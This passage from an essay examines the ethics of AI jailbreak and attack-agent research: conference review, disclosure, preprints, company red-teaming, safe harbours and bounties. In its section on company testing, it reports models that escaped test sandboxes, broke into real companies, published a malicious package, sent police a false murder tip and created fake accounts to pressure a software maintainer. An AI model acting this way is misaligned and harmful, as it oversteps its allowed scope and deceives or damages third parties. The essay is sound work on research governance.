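Each of these had precedents. An ordinary network scanner can have catastrophic effects on fragile power plant equipment, but few people have access to that equipment. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attacks, opened hacking to less skilled people, but its operator still chose the target. According to the paper, earlier tools that lacked one limit were still constrained by another, but agents remove all the limits at once.

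That makes responsibility difficult to assign. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds the best available safeguards into an agent. A user later swaps in a stronger model, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen. Under Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed responsibility, everyone who contributed to the outcome would by default be responsible, whatever they intended. In many other traditions, people are to blame only for what they could foresee and prevent. Happe and colleagues think the developer still contributed to the outcome but the case for blame is weaker, and that users remain responsible for the foreseeable actions of agents they set to work.

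The thought experiment is less comforting for a developer today than it would have been in 2023. Nobody can predict exactly how a future model will evade a safeguard, but everyone in the field now knows that stronger models are coming, so a reviewer can reasonably ask what an agent might do with next year's model.

Coordinated disclosure does not help much here, because there is no single maker to warn about an agent that looks for flaws by itself. The paper still says that researchers must report any flaws their agents discover, just as if a person had found them.

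Requiring a human to approve each step can stop an honest tester from doing accidental damage, but a criminal will approve the attack. Happe and colleagues therefore call it a safety measure, not a security measure.

The paper suggests borrowing safeguards from biology. Before researchers publish a dangerous capability, review boards with a specific mandate could assess the risk that it will spread. Researchers would test the most dangerous systems only in isolation and not release them openly. The proposal is short and leaves open who would appoint the boards and where the threshold would lie. The paper also acknowledges that attack agents, unlike biological weapons, don't require an expensive laboratory.

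For conferences, they recommend a structured assessment of dual use in each paper. It would cover how much the work helps attackers compared with defenders, what safeguards it has, whether anyone could undo the release and how easily others could use the agent. Authors should also state which actions the scaffold refuses, which it cannot reliably refuse and what happens if someone modifies it. These are still documentation requirements, so Happe and Cito's objection in the audit applies to them, but the answers are specific enough for a reviewer to check.

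Structured access is a middle ground between full release and secrecy, in which people use a system through a service that can monitor and restrict them. The paper recommends it, along with customer identity checks, for models with offensive abilities. It also gives an example of safeguards hindering defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use an Anthropic model to investigate, but its safeguards made it refuse, so they turned to a freely downloadable model.

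It is uncertain how much harm open publication does. The paper cites a ransomware operation from July 2026, the first documented case in which a language model carried out the whole attack, and an AI-driven break-in at Thailand's finance ministry that used open-source agent software. It traces neither to an academic prototype. On the defensive side, Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in Firefox in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 the year before, and described how an Anthropic model had helped. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term but think defenders might catch up later.

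### The example study by the same measures

The invented jailbreak study would not be in the audit, because the team built no agent, but it would still do badly by the audit's measures. Like the researchers in the nine papers, the team got past the safeguards of several companies' models and told none of the companies. It also wants to release its code and prompts, which would leave the study without a countermeasure on the strict count. Adding a paragraph of advice would give the study a countermeasure on the most charitable count, although a fraudster could still use every prompt.

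A board like the one Happe and colleagues propose could do more if its mandate covered jailbreaks as well as agents. It would see the study before publication and be responsible for asking who else could use the method. It could also ask the team to tell the companies and wait for a fix before putting the prompts online, a request that makes little sense for a general attack agent.

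## Ethics review at machine-learning conferences

A team with a new jailbreak can submit it to a security conference or to one of the big machine-learning conferences, where most reviewers work on subjects other than security. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover language technology. Their size makes careful review difficult. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

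### From an impact statement to a code of ethics

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020 and required every paper to include a broader impact statement, in which authors described in their own words what good and harm their work might do. The following year the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, which authors still have to complete. Because everyone gets the same questions, reviewers can compare the answers more easily, but they learn little about a difficult case from a one-line answer.

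The conference then released a draft code of ethics in 2022 and adopted the code in April 2023, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023). Under the code, authors should consider whether others could misuse their technology to harm people and whether it could open security holes in real systems. Authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

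Another clause in the NeurIPS code prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, this would rule out most jailbreak papers, because a fraudster could use the methods they describe. NeurIPS publishes attack papers, so it evidently doesn't read the clause literally.

The ethics code also expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, which makes it harder to be cautious about what they publish. The 2026 version relaxes this slightly by accepting a description of the source code instead of the source code itself. A team could therefore explain how its jailbreak works and keep the prompts private.

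### From a flag to a decision

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) allows a reviewer or the area chair overseeing a paper to flag it for a possible violation of the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers, who are separately recruited volunteers, then write comments. The authors can reply, and the regular reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

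A paper can also be rejected for ethical reasons without an ethics reviewer seeing it. Regular reviewers score each paper from 1 to 6, and the review form lists unaddressed ethical considerations as a possible reason for a 1. An author would find it hard to tell such a rejection from one made for other reasons.

For NeurIPS 2026, the main ethics review period was July 6 to 20, with a few more weeks for late cases, and each ethics reviewer took up to five papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) stresses that the process is not punitive. When NeurIPS has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

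Ethics reviewers also have a narrow assignment. NeurIPS (2024) told them to evaluate mainly the risks that the regular reviewers had flagged. If a reviewer flags a jailbreak paper for its offensive examples, the ethics reviewer may never consider whether the affected companies know about the jailbreak. Regular reviewers don't have to read the supplementary files, where authors are likely to put code and long lists of prompts.

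Few of the volunteers specialise in attacks. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that 92 of that year's 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness, and 34 in privacy and security, for which the form gave consent as its example. This mix suited a field worried about face recognition and biased data, but is less obviously suited to deciding whether a company can fix a jailbreak.

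The public sees only part of the process. NeurIPS publishes the regular reviews of accepted papers, but the authors decide whether to release the ethics review. Rejected papers become public only if their authors agree, so a team whose paper is rejected on ethical grounds can keep the rejection private.

### What the checklist asks of an attack paper

The 2025 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer each with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm.

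One question is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Under the guidelines, authors should point out any direct path to a harmful use. A jailbreak has such a path, so its authors cannot honestly answer "not applicable". But they can answer "yes" if the paper includes even a poor paragraph on misuse, because the question is only whether the discussion exists.

Another question concerns safeguards on the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Attack code is neither data nor a model, so an author who reads the question literally could answer "not applicable" while putting a working attack online. That answer is harder to justify for a collection of jailbreak prompts, which is plainly data.

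*HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a method that alters pictures and captions so that a model no longer matches them correctly, and the source code is public. The researchers answered "yes" on societal impact and "not applicable" on safeguards, because they released no data or models with significant potential for misuse. That answer is fair for their paper, since mismatched captions are unlikely to hurt anyone, but researchers could give the same answer for a far more dangerous attack.

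Two further questions cover paid online workers, human subjects and approval by an ethics board. "Not applicable" means the paper involves no crowdsourcing or research with human subjects. This is true if a team types its own requests into a chatbot and reads the answers itself. Liu and colleagues answered "not applicable" to both questions, and almost any jailbreak team could do the same.

Authors also have to decide for themselves when people who help with a study count as subjects. For *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on how AI agents plan experiments, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had two unpaid labmates score the agents' reasoning. The researchers answered "not applicable" and explained that they considered a formal review unnecessary for a voluntary assessment of model outputs. That seems reasonable for chemistry, but the argument would have been weaker if the labmates had spent a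 week grading instructions for violence.

The checklist has no question about whether the authors have told a company about a flaw. The subject comes up only indirectly, when authors state whether their research conforms with the code of ethics "in every respect". Most authors could answer a separate question about disclosure in a second, and a jailbreak team would have to give an answer that reviewers could check.

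NeurIPS requires authors to state whether they have respected the terms of use of existing code, data and models. This is probably more awkward for attack researchers than NeurIPS intended, because someone who has jailbroken a commercial model through an ordinary account may have to answer "no", even though merely testing a chatbot is hardly the main ethical problem.

### How ACL, ICML and ICLR differ

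Most ACL conferences now get their reviews from ACL Rolling Review, a shared service. Authors send a paper to the service, then decide whether to commit it to a particular conference after they have the reviews. Under the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024), reviewers or the editors handling a paper can flag it for ethics review and give a reason. Ethics chairs then decide whether it needs an in-depth review by ethics reviewers.

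The guidelines reserve full review for papers with "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of the field. This keeps the number of reviews manageable, but as researchers publish more jailbreak papers, each new one looks less unusual and is less likely to qualify. A missing ethics section is not a reason for full review either, because the section is optional.

ACL ethics reviewers make recommendations to the people running the conference, who decide and can reject a paper on ethical grounds, sometimes without consulting the ethics reviewers. At the 2021 ACL conference, an area chair rejected one on these grounds during regular review. The ethics chairs let the decision stand because they did not want to be the only ones who could make such rejections.

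Since 2024, ICML has required every paper to include an impact statement similar to the old NeurIPS one, but its template includes a stock sentence for authors who see nothing that needs highlighting. ICLR makes an ethics statement optional and requires authors to follow its code of ethics. Its review form lets reviewers flag a paper for "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", which describes a jailbreak better than any of the 2021 NeurIPS categories. At both conferences, a reviewer's flag can bring in ethics reviewers, whose role is advisory. The programme chairs make the final decision on every paper and can therefore reject one for ethical reasons.

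At all four, as at the security conferences, specialists in ethics normally see a paper only if a regular reviewer raises a concern.

### How many papers reviewers flag, and what follows

In a typical year, NeurIPS reviewers flag three or four papers in a hundred for ethics review. The conference's most recent count appears to be in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023), which does not report outcomes. More recent figures come from *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table ACL keeps to help new chairs estimate their workload.

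| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given an ethics review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 250 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected on ethical grounds |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | Not stated | Not stated |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 27 with major issues, 4 recommended for rejection |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 conditional acceptances, 10 rejections |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | No conditional acceptances or rejections |

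Conferences rarely reject papers on ethical grounds, and the figures in the table may overstate how often they do. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) shows that the four rejections for 2024 were recommendations. Only one of those papers was then committed to the conference, which rejected it. The ten rejections for 2025 may also be recommendations. Of seven papers with major issues that were committed to ACL in 2024, the conference accepted three.

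The zeros for EACL 2026 may partly reflect poor communication. The ethics chair said she did not meet the programme chairs until after authors had received their results, though some area chairs may have used the ethics reviews in their decisions.

In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 91 main-track papers for privacy and security and 76 for inappropriate applications, but neither count separates attack papers from the rest. Either group could include jailbreaks alongside leaked medical data or surveillance tools. The chairs' comments discuss attacks specifically. Bengio and colleagues wrote that common problems in 2021 included attacks on publicly deployed systems that were published without adequate disclosure to those responsible for the systems. In 2024, the ACL chairs named attacks on language models as one of three prominent themes. They recommended that researchers get legal advice before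 starting and follow coordinated disclosure.

Researchers do not seem to have routinely followed this advice. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined research on the security of language technology and found "alarming gaps" in harm minimisation and responsible disclosure. Many people in the field came from linguistics or machine learning and were not trained in the customs of security research.

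#### Which papers get flagged is partly luck

Ethics flags can be unreliable. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on the first committee flagged 23 and those on the second flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had roughly a one in eight chance of being flagged by the other.

Bengio and colleagues found that ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. For about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one reviewer saw an ethical issue. Some disagreement is normal, since scientific reviewers also disagree about quality, but a system that relies on one person ticking a box will miss many papers that a second person would have caught.

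False alarms take up time that could go to papers that need ethics review. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 419 main-track papers were flagged and that 103 of them had no apparent ethical issue. Reviewers flagged more than 112 without giving a reason. NeurIPS has since required reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flag a paper.

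In 2021 and 2022, the chairs also searched for keywords such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to find papers that reviewers had missed. A search for "jailbreak" would be just as easy. Someone would have to sort the results, which would include many harmless papers, such as work on defences, but that still seems a better use of time than reading flags with no explanation. Hantke and colleagues heard random checks suggested for security conferences. A keyword search would work even at a conference where such checks would mostly turn up papers that raise no ethical issues.

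Growth in submissions makes ethics review harder. If reviewers flagged papers in 2025 at the 2023 main-track rate of 3.2%, ethics reviewers had about 690 papers to assess.

### When the attack is public before anyone reviews it

Machine-learning researchers usually post a preprint, a public version of a paper that no conference has reviewed yet. They do this to establish that they were first and to get comments, and because few want to wait months for a decision in such a fast-moving field. This is harmless for most papers, but it can make ethics review of a working attack almost pointless, because people can copy the method before review begins.

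NeurIPS allows preprints under the authors' names but forbids reviewers to search for them, since reviewers are not supposed to know whose work they are judging. This is a sensible rule for fairness, but it also bars a reviewer who worries about the release of a jailbreak from checking whether the authors have already released it.

ICLR posts submissions on a public website during review, with the authors' names hidden, so anyone can read the method. A team that wants to keep its attack private until a company has fixed the flaw has to leave out the details or submit later. Until 2024, ACL restricted preprints around the submission deadline to keep reviewers from learning the authors' names.

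The best-known jailbreak paper of the early chatbot years, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, appeared as a preprint in July 2023. It described an automated way to find jailbreaks that also worked on commercial models. Zou, Wang and colleagues informed the companies running those models before publication, then released the paper and code together.

Their ethics statement defends full disclosure on the grounds that the techniques were simple, similar ones had already been published, and any determined team would have found them. They expected some of their examples to stop working because the companies knew about them, but doubted that anyone could fully fix the underlying weakness.

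The researchers thought these decisions through, and they told the companies first, which many later teams did not do. But they made the decisions alone, and no conference committee could have reversed the release afterwards.

Conferences could address this without banning preprints by requiring researchers to notify the affected companies before making an attack paper public anywhere, and by treating a breach as a reason for rejection. The NeurIPS code arguably implies this requirement already, since a team that posts a jailbreak without warning is not following anyone's disclosure procedure. NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate after acceptance and to withdraw a paper's published status.

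### Are jailbreak papers worth publishing?

Javier Rando, a researcher in AI security, argued in *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (2025), a post for ICLR's blog track, that too many jailbreak papers teach readers nothing new, a criticism that has little to do with danger. Researchers have known for years that language models can be jailbroken. Rando thinks the work has become a race for higher success rates, much like the annual contests in which image-recognition teams once pursued small gains, and would rather see research that uncovers new kinds of vulnerability.

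If this is right, it weakens the usual justification for publishing. An author who claims that an attack helps defenders should be able to say what defenders will learn from it. They learn little from another demonstration that models can be jailbroken, or from a success rate a few points above last year's.

Rando's argument gives conferences a good scientific reason to reject papers with little new in them, but it does not show that such papers are dangerous, since they also offer little to criminals. The hard cases are papers with new results, such as a method that works on nearly every model, because both defenders and attackers can gain a lot from them.

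The case for openness is strongest where someone has claimed that a system is safe. A company that announces a robust safeguard wants people to believe in it, and outsiders can test the claim only by attacking the system. Academic claims need the same testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had mostly reported near-zero attack success rates. Without this research, people might have relied on ineffective defences.

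Defenders also need attacks to test their defences against. A university group cannot evaluate a new filter without a collection of current jailbreaks. Companies get private reports of attacks, but university groups and people who run downloadable models on their own computers do not.

These are good arguments for publishing the finding and letting other researchers check it, but weaker ones for giving everyone every working prompt on the first day. A team can describe the method, report how often it worked and share the prompts with researchers who ask, as the *ADVERSA* team did. This is less convenient, and someone has to decide who counts as a researcher, which can shut out well-intentioned independent people. These drawbacks seem worth accepting for a jailbreak that still works on commercial models, until the companies have had time to respond, but not for one that stopped working last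 year.

Machine-learning conferences could help by changing what they reward. As long as a higher attack success rate on popular models is enough to get a paper accepted, students will keep writing such papers, and ethics reviewers will keep getting submissions whose benefits are hard to find.

### The example study at NeurIPS

The hypothetical jailbreak study would count as an ordinary submission at NeurIPS. On the checklist, the team could truthfully answer "not applicable" to the questions about human subjects and ethics boards. It would answer "yes" to the question about societal impact after adding a paragraph about misuse.

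Other questions would be harder to answer. The prompts could obviously be misused, and the team plans to release them without safeguards, so the honest answer about safeguards is "no". The team would also have trouble stating that the research conforms with the code of ethics in every respect when it has not yet told the companies. A careful team would notice this and write to them before submitting, but a careless one would tick "yes", and the procedure would not automatically detect the error.

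The outcome then depends on the reviewers. An untested jailbreak of several commercial models is more conspicuous than most ethical problems, so reviewers are probably more likely to flag it than the 2021 experiment suggests. But a reviewer who mainly cares about the success rate could easily let it pass. The paper would then be judged on its scientific merits, and the prompts would go online with it.

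If someone did flag the paper for lack of disclosure, an ethics reviewer would most likely recommend telling the companies and withholding some of the prompts. The programme chairs could make acceptance conditional on this. The team would have good reason to agree, since all eight papers that NeurIPS accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 were published. Rejection would be unlikely unless the team refused.

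Disclosure would depend less on luck at a security conference. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P have rules on when authors must tell a company about a flaw, and their reviewers handle disclosure regularly, so someone would almost certainly ask when the team had told the company. NeurIPS states the same obligation in one line of a long code of ethics. At ICLR, the public could read about the jailbreak before anyone asked whether the company had been told.

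## AI companies as testers and as gatekeepers

AI companies attack their own models before release, and most of that work never becomes a conference paper. They also decide which outsiders may attack those models, and on what terms. The Common Rule seldom covers a company that tests its own product with its own money, so in both roles the company usually reviews itself.

### A false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was in an automated test that required it to come up with example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described a murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although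 the website didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

The tip did not mislead the investigation. Police told reporters that the website's records listed it as spam and that it never reached them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the department on October 7 (October 8, by Anthropic's account). Police were angrier about the timing, and the department called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay was closer to twelve weeks, including more than a week after Anthropic knew.

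Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case on October 9, along with others in which Claude models exploited a software flaw on an outside server or got around a restriction on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

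The police tip came from a test, but some other cases came from ordinary work. In one, an Anthropic researcher was using a model for a statistics project when the model took data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Even strict research review would probably miss that case, because nobody was studying the model at the time.

The Philadelphia test, by contrast, was designed to send a model to websites whose owners had not agreed to take part. The only protection for them that Bot Mutiny's account describes was a list of forbidden actions, which someone had to get exactly right. A reviewer with no technical training could have asked what would happen on a page with a form for complaints, emergencies or crime reports.

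### Other tests that reached strangers in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation.

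All three began as hacking exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied the environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published a harmful package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, a model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's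 application. It stopped when it became clear that the target was real.

The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. People harmed by a test like this may therefore depend entirely on the tester to find the damage and tell them.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Staff came across it while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

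During a security test in May, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, and that Google says the model stopped each time. In early August, OpenAI revealed that two more of its models had escaped from tests (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026). In September, it released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour.

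Government testing has also led to incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately switched on, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) gives a total of 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents.

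In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says the incident caused no real-world harm but was still serious. The maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux maintainers in the Minnesota study. But the Minnesota researchers had planned their deception and could at least have asked a review board about it, whereas no one at the institute had planned this one.

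### Who approved the tests

Anthropic's July report explains at length how the three tests went wrong but does not say who approved them. The company regularly runs such exercises before releasing a model. Neither that report nor the follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), mentions any outside body that examined a test before it began.

After the incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This access is generous, but it depended on Anthropic's consent. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the October disclosures and said they showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". The White House has also ordered AI companies to report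 security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Such reports may help people who run later tests, but a duty to report does not require anyone to review a test in advance.

Advance review by an ordinary ethics committee probably would not have prevented the incidents in the Irregular exercises. According to the plan, the models had no internet access. Neither company knew otherwise, and a committee that read the plan would have believed it. Someone had to check the connection to find the error. Anthropic concedes that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

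The Philadelphia and British tests involved contact with the live internet by design. A committee could have seen this in the written plans and asked who the tests might reach.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the testers verify this before each one.
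- Testers have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision, before the real runs start.
- They check that the exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task often looks for a solution elsewhere.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed, as orders and not as descriptions of the environment.
- A monitor follows each run, ends it if the model goes beyond the allowed scope, and alerts a person.

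Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. These practices protect against harm from the experiment better than anything an IRB or a conference requires, and they came from people who understand how the tests failed. But the people who want to run the test also decide whether it meets the conditions. Requiring one person from outside the project to sign off on any test with live internet access would not slow the work down much.

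The company's changing account of the July incidents is a good reason to want such a person. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had apparently taken the real internet for a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated reasoning. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its product look worse, but its official account for nearly six weeks was the version more favourable to the company.

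### Terms of service and reporting channels

The same companies act as gatekeepers for outside researchers. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has a similar rule with an exception for people the company has authorised. Read literally, these rules forbid almost any jailbreak study on an ordinary account.

Researchers who access a model through an intermediary may need the intermediary's approval as well as the developer's. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through a single account, has its own approval requirement.

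Companies rarely sue researchers for testing a chatbot and are more likely to close their accounts. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after he showed that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A ban can damage a study because the team can no longer repeat its measurements. A company may also impose a ban automatically, without anyone considering whether the customer was a researcher.

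Most large developers also have a channel for reporting flaws. These channels grew out of software security, where a flaw is a fault in particular code, and a jailbreak doesn't always fit that definition. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and directed people to a separate form for them. Researchers also won't use a channel if they don't think they have anything to report, which may explain the agent papers whose authors bypassed safeguards without telling the provider.

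### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, ban or prosecute researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They argued that terms of service meant to stop criminals also deter people who test models in the public interest. They considered companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, because the company picks the participants and can favour those it expects to be friendly.

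The proposal has two parts. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. A company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by reading prompts, so Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted third parties, such as universities, vouch for people, or at least giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

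Companies have taken up the legal part more readily than the technical part. Several had already made such promises for conventional security research, and OpenAI extended its own to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. The slower progress on the technical part is unfortunate for most jailbreak researchers, who have more reason to fear a ban than a lawsuit.

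### The copyright ruling

American researchers also tried to get legal protection from the government. Section 1201 of US copyright law bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and an existing exemption protects good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI testing asked for another exemption to cover research into bias and other harmful output from AI models.

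The office refused, mainly because it thought the request was aimed at the wrong law. The researchers faced problems such as closed accounts and restrictive terms, which come from a company's control over its own service. An exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped a company from banning them. The office also doubted that many of their techniques, such as writing clever prompts, amount to breaking a digital lock.

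The ruling was less of a defeat for researchers than it sounds, because if a jailbreak prompt doesn't bypass an access control, section 1201 doesn't forbid it and no exemption is needed. But the ruling gave researchers no right to use the service, so the company can still grant or withdraw access.

### Bounties and contests

Companies give researchers permission to attack their systems through bounty programs, which pay set rewards for specified jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard, and four winners shared $55,000. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a model to answer the company's set of biology questions. It chose participants from a pool of applicants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

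Contests do something similar on a larger scale. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people attack models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a 2025 contest in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents. More than 60,000 succeeded. Contest organisers choose the targets and can set them up in simulations, so entrants do not need to experiment on other people's live systems.

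Bounties and contests prevent many of the harms an ethics reviewer would worry about. A bounty gives the company time to fix a flaw, and a confidentiality agreement keeps the prompts away from fraudsters. But the agreement can also keep the public from learning that a safeguard failed. The sponsor also decides which questions to pay for. A company seems more likely to pay for a jailbreak of a filter it wants to improve than for evidence that its best-selling product gives dangerous advice to teenagers.

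### Why permission is not ethics review

Companies have a good case for keeping some control. A request for bomb-making instructions looks the same whether a researcher or a terrorist types it, and anyone can claim to be doing research. If companies had to accept every such claim, criminals would learn to make it. Also, only the company can repair a model that runs on its own servers, and it has a reasonable interest in hearing about a flaw before everyone else.

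The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for letting developers restrict outside testers. All four break-ins that Anthropic had reported by September happened in environments built by an outside partner, and the British incident happened at an independent government institute. A model without its usual safeguards is dangerous if handled carelessly, and the developer may be the only party able to insist on proper precautions. Giving outside testers full freedom would have made such accidents more likely.

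But unlike an ethics reviewer, a company deciding whether to permit a study mainly considers whether the research fits the company's own rules and interests. Those interests often match the public's, since no company wants its model to help fraudsters. They diverge when a study could embarrass the company, for example by showing that an expensive safeguard hardly works. The company can then refuse access and call it a safety decision, and outsiders usually cannot check the claim because companies rarely publish their reasons.

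A company can also be too generous in what it permits. Suppose it lets a team plant hidden instructions on public web pages to see whether its AI assistant follows them. The assistant's users have not agreed to the test, and neither have people using other companies' assistants that happen to read the same pages.

A safe harbour has the same limit. A company can waive its own right to sue, but not the rights of a hospital whose computers a test has damaged. A promise not to sue also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a study is worth its risks. Researchers who follow the disclosure rules can be fully protected while they do something pointless and harmful, and a valuable study that breaks a minor rule may have no protection. The proposal by Longpre and colleagues would remove an obstacle to research, as they intended, but it was never meant to replace a review of the research itself.

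A university with a suitable committee could review the ethics of a study and vouch for the researchers at the same time, and an AI company would then not block their accounts. Neither could do this as well alone, because the company can't examine every applicant and the university can't unlock accounts.

### The Fable jailbreak and the problem of judging severity

The public needs different levels of protection from a jailbreak depending on how serious it is. The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed how hard it is to find someone neutral to judge how serious a jailbreak is. A US government order had taken two models offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

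Anthropic was probably the best informed, because it had the model, its records and people who had spent months on the safeguards. But it was also losing customers every day the models were off, so it had an interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor. That doesn't make its assessment wrong, but a competent outsider with the demonstration could have tested within days whether other public models found the same flaws.

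The government had no product to defend, but according to Anthropic, its order gave no details. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials knew of something worse than the demonstration Anthropic had seen or had overestimated an ordinary jailbreak. The new filter introduced when the models returned does not settle the question either, because a company in that position would want to block the technique even if it thought the technique was harmless.

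Even the independent institutes that seem best placed to referee have ties to AI companies. The AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so a serious jailbreak would have reflected badly on its work. METR depends on companies for access. A rival developer would have the skills but an even clearer conflict of interest.

No one with the necessary knowledge is entirely neutral, so it makes more sense to improve the procedure than to look for a neutral assessor. Several assessors with different interests could examine the same demonstration against criteria fixed beforehand: whether the jailbreak works on many kinds of request, how much its output adds to what people can already get from other models, and how much skill it takes to use. They could then publish their reasons without the prompts. They might still disagree, but outsiders could see what they disagreed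 about.

### What a provider could do about the example study

The team with the invented jailbreak used ordinary paid accounts and asked no one for permission. If one of the companies noticed the unusual requests, it could close the team's account for breaking its terms. Closing the account would interrupt an experiment that endangered nobody, and the team would still have a working jailbreak but be less inclined to talk to the company.

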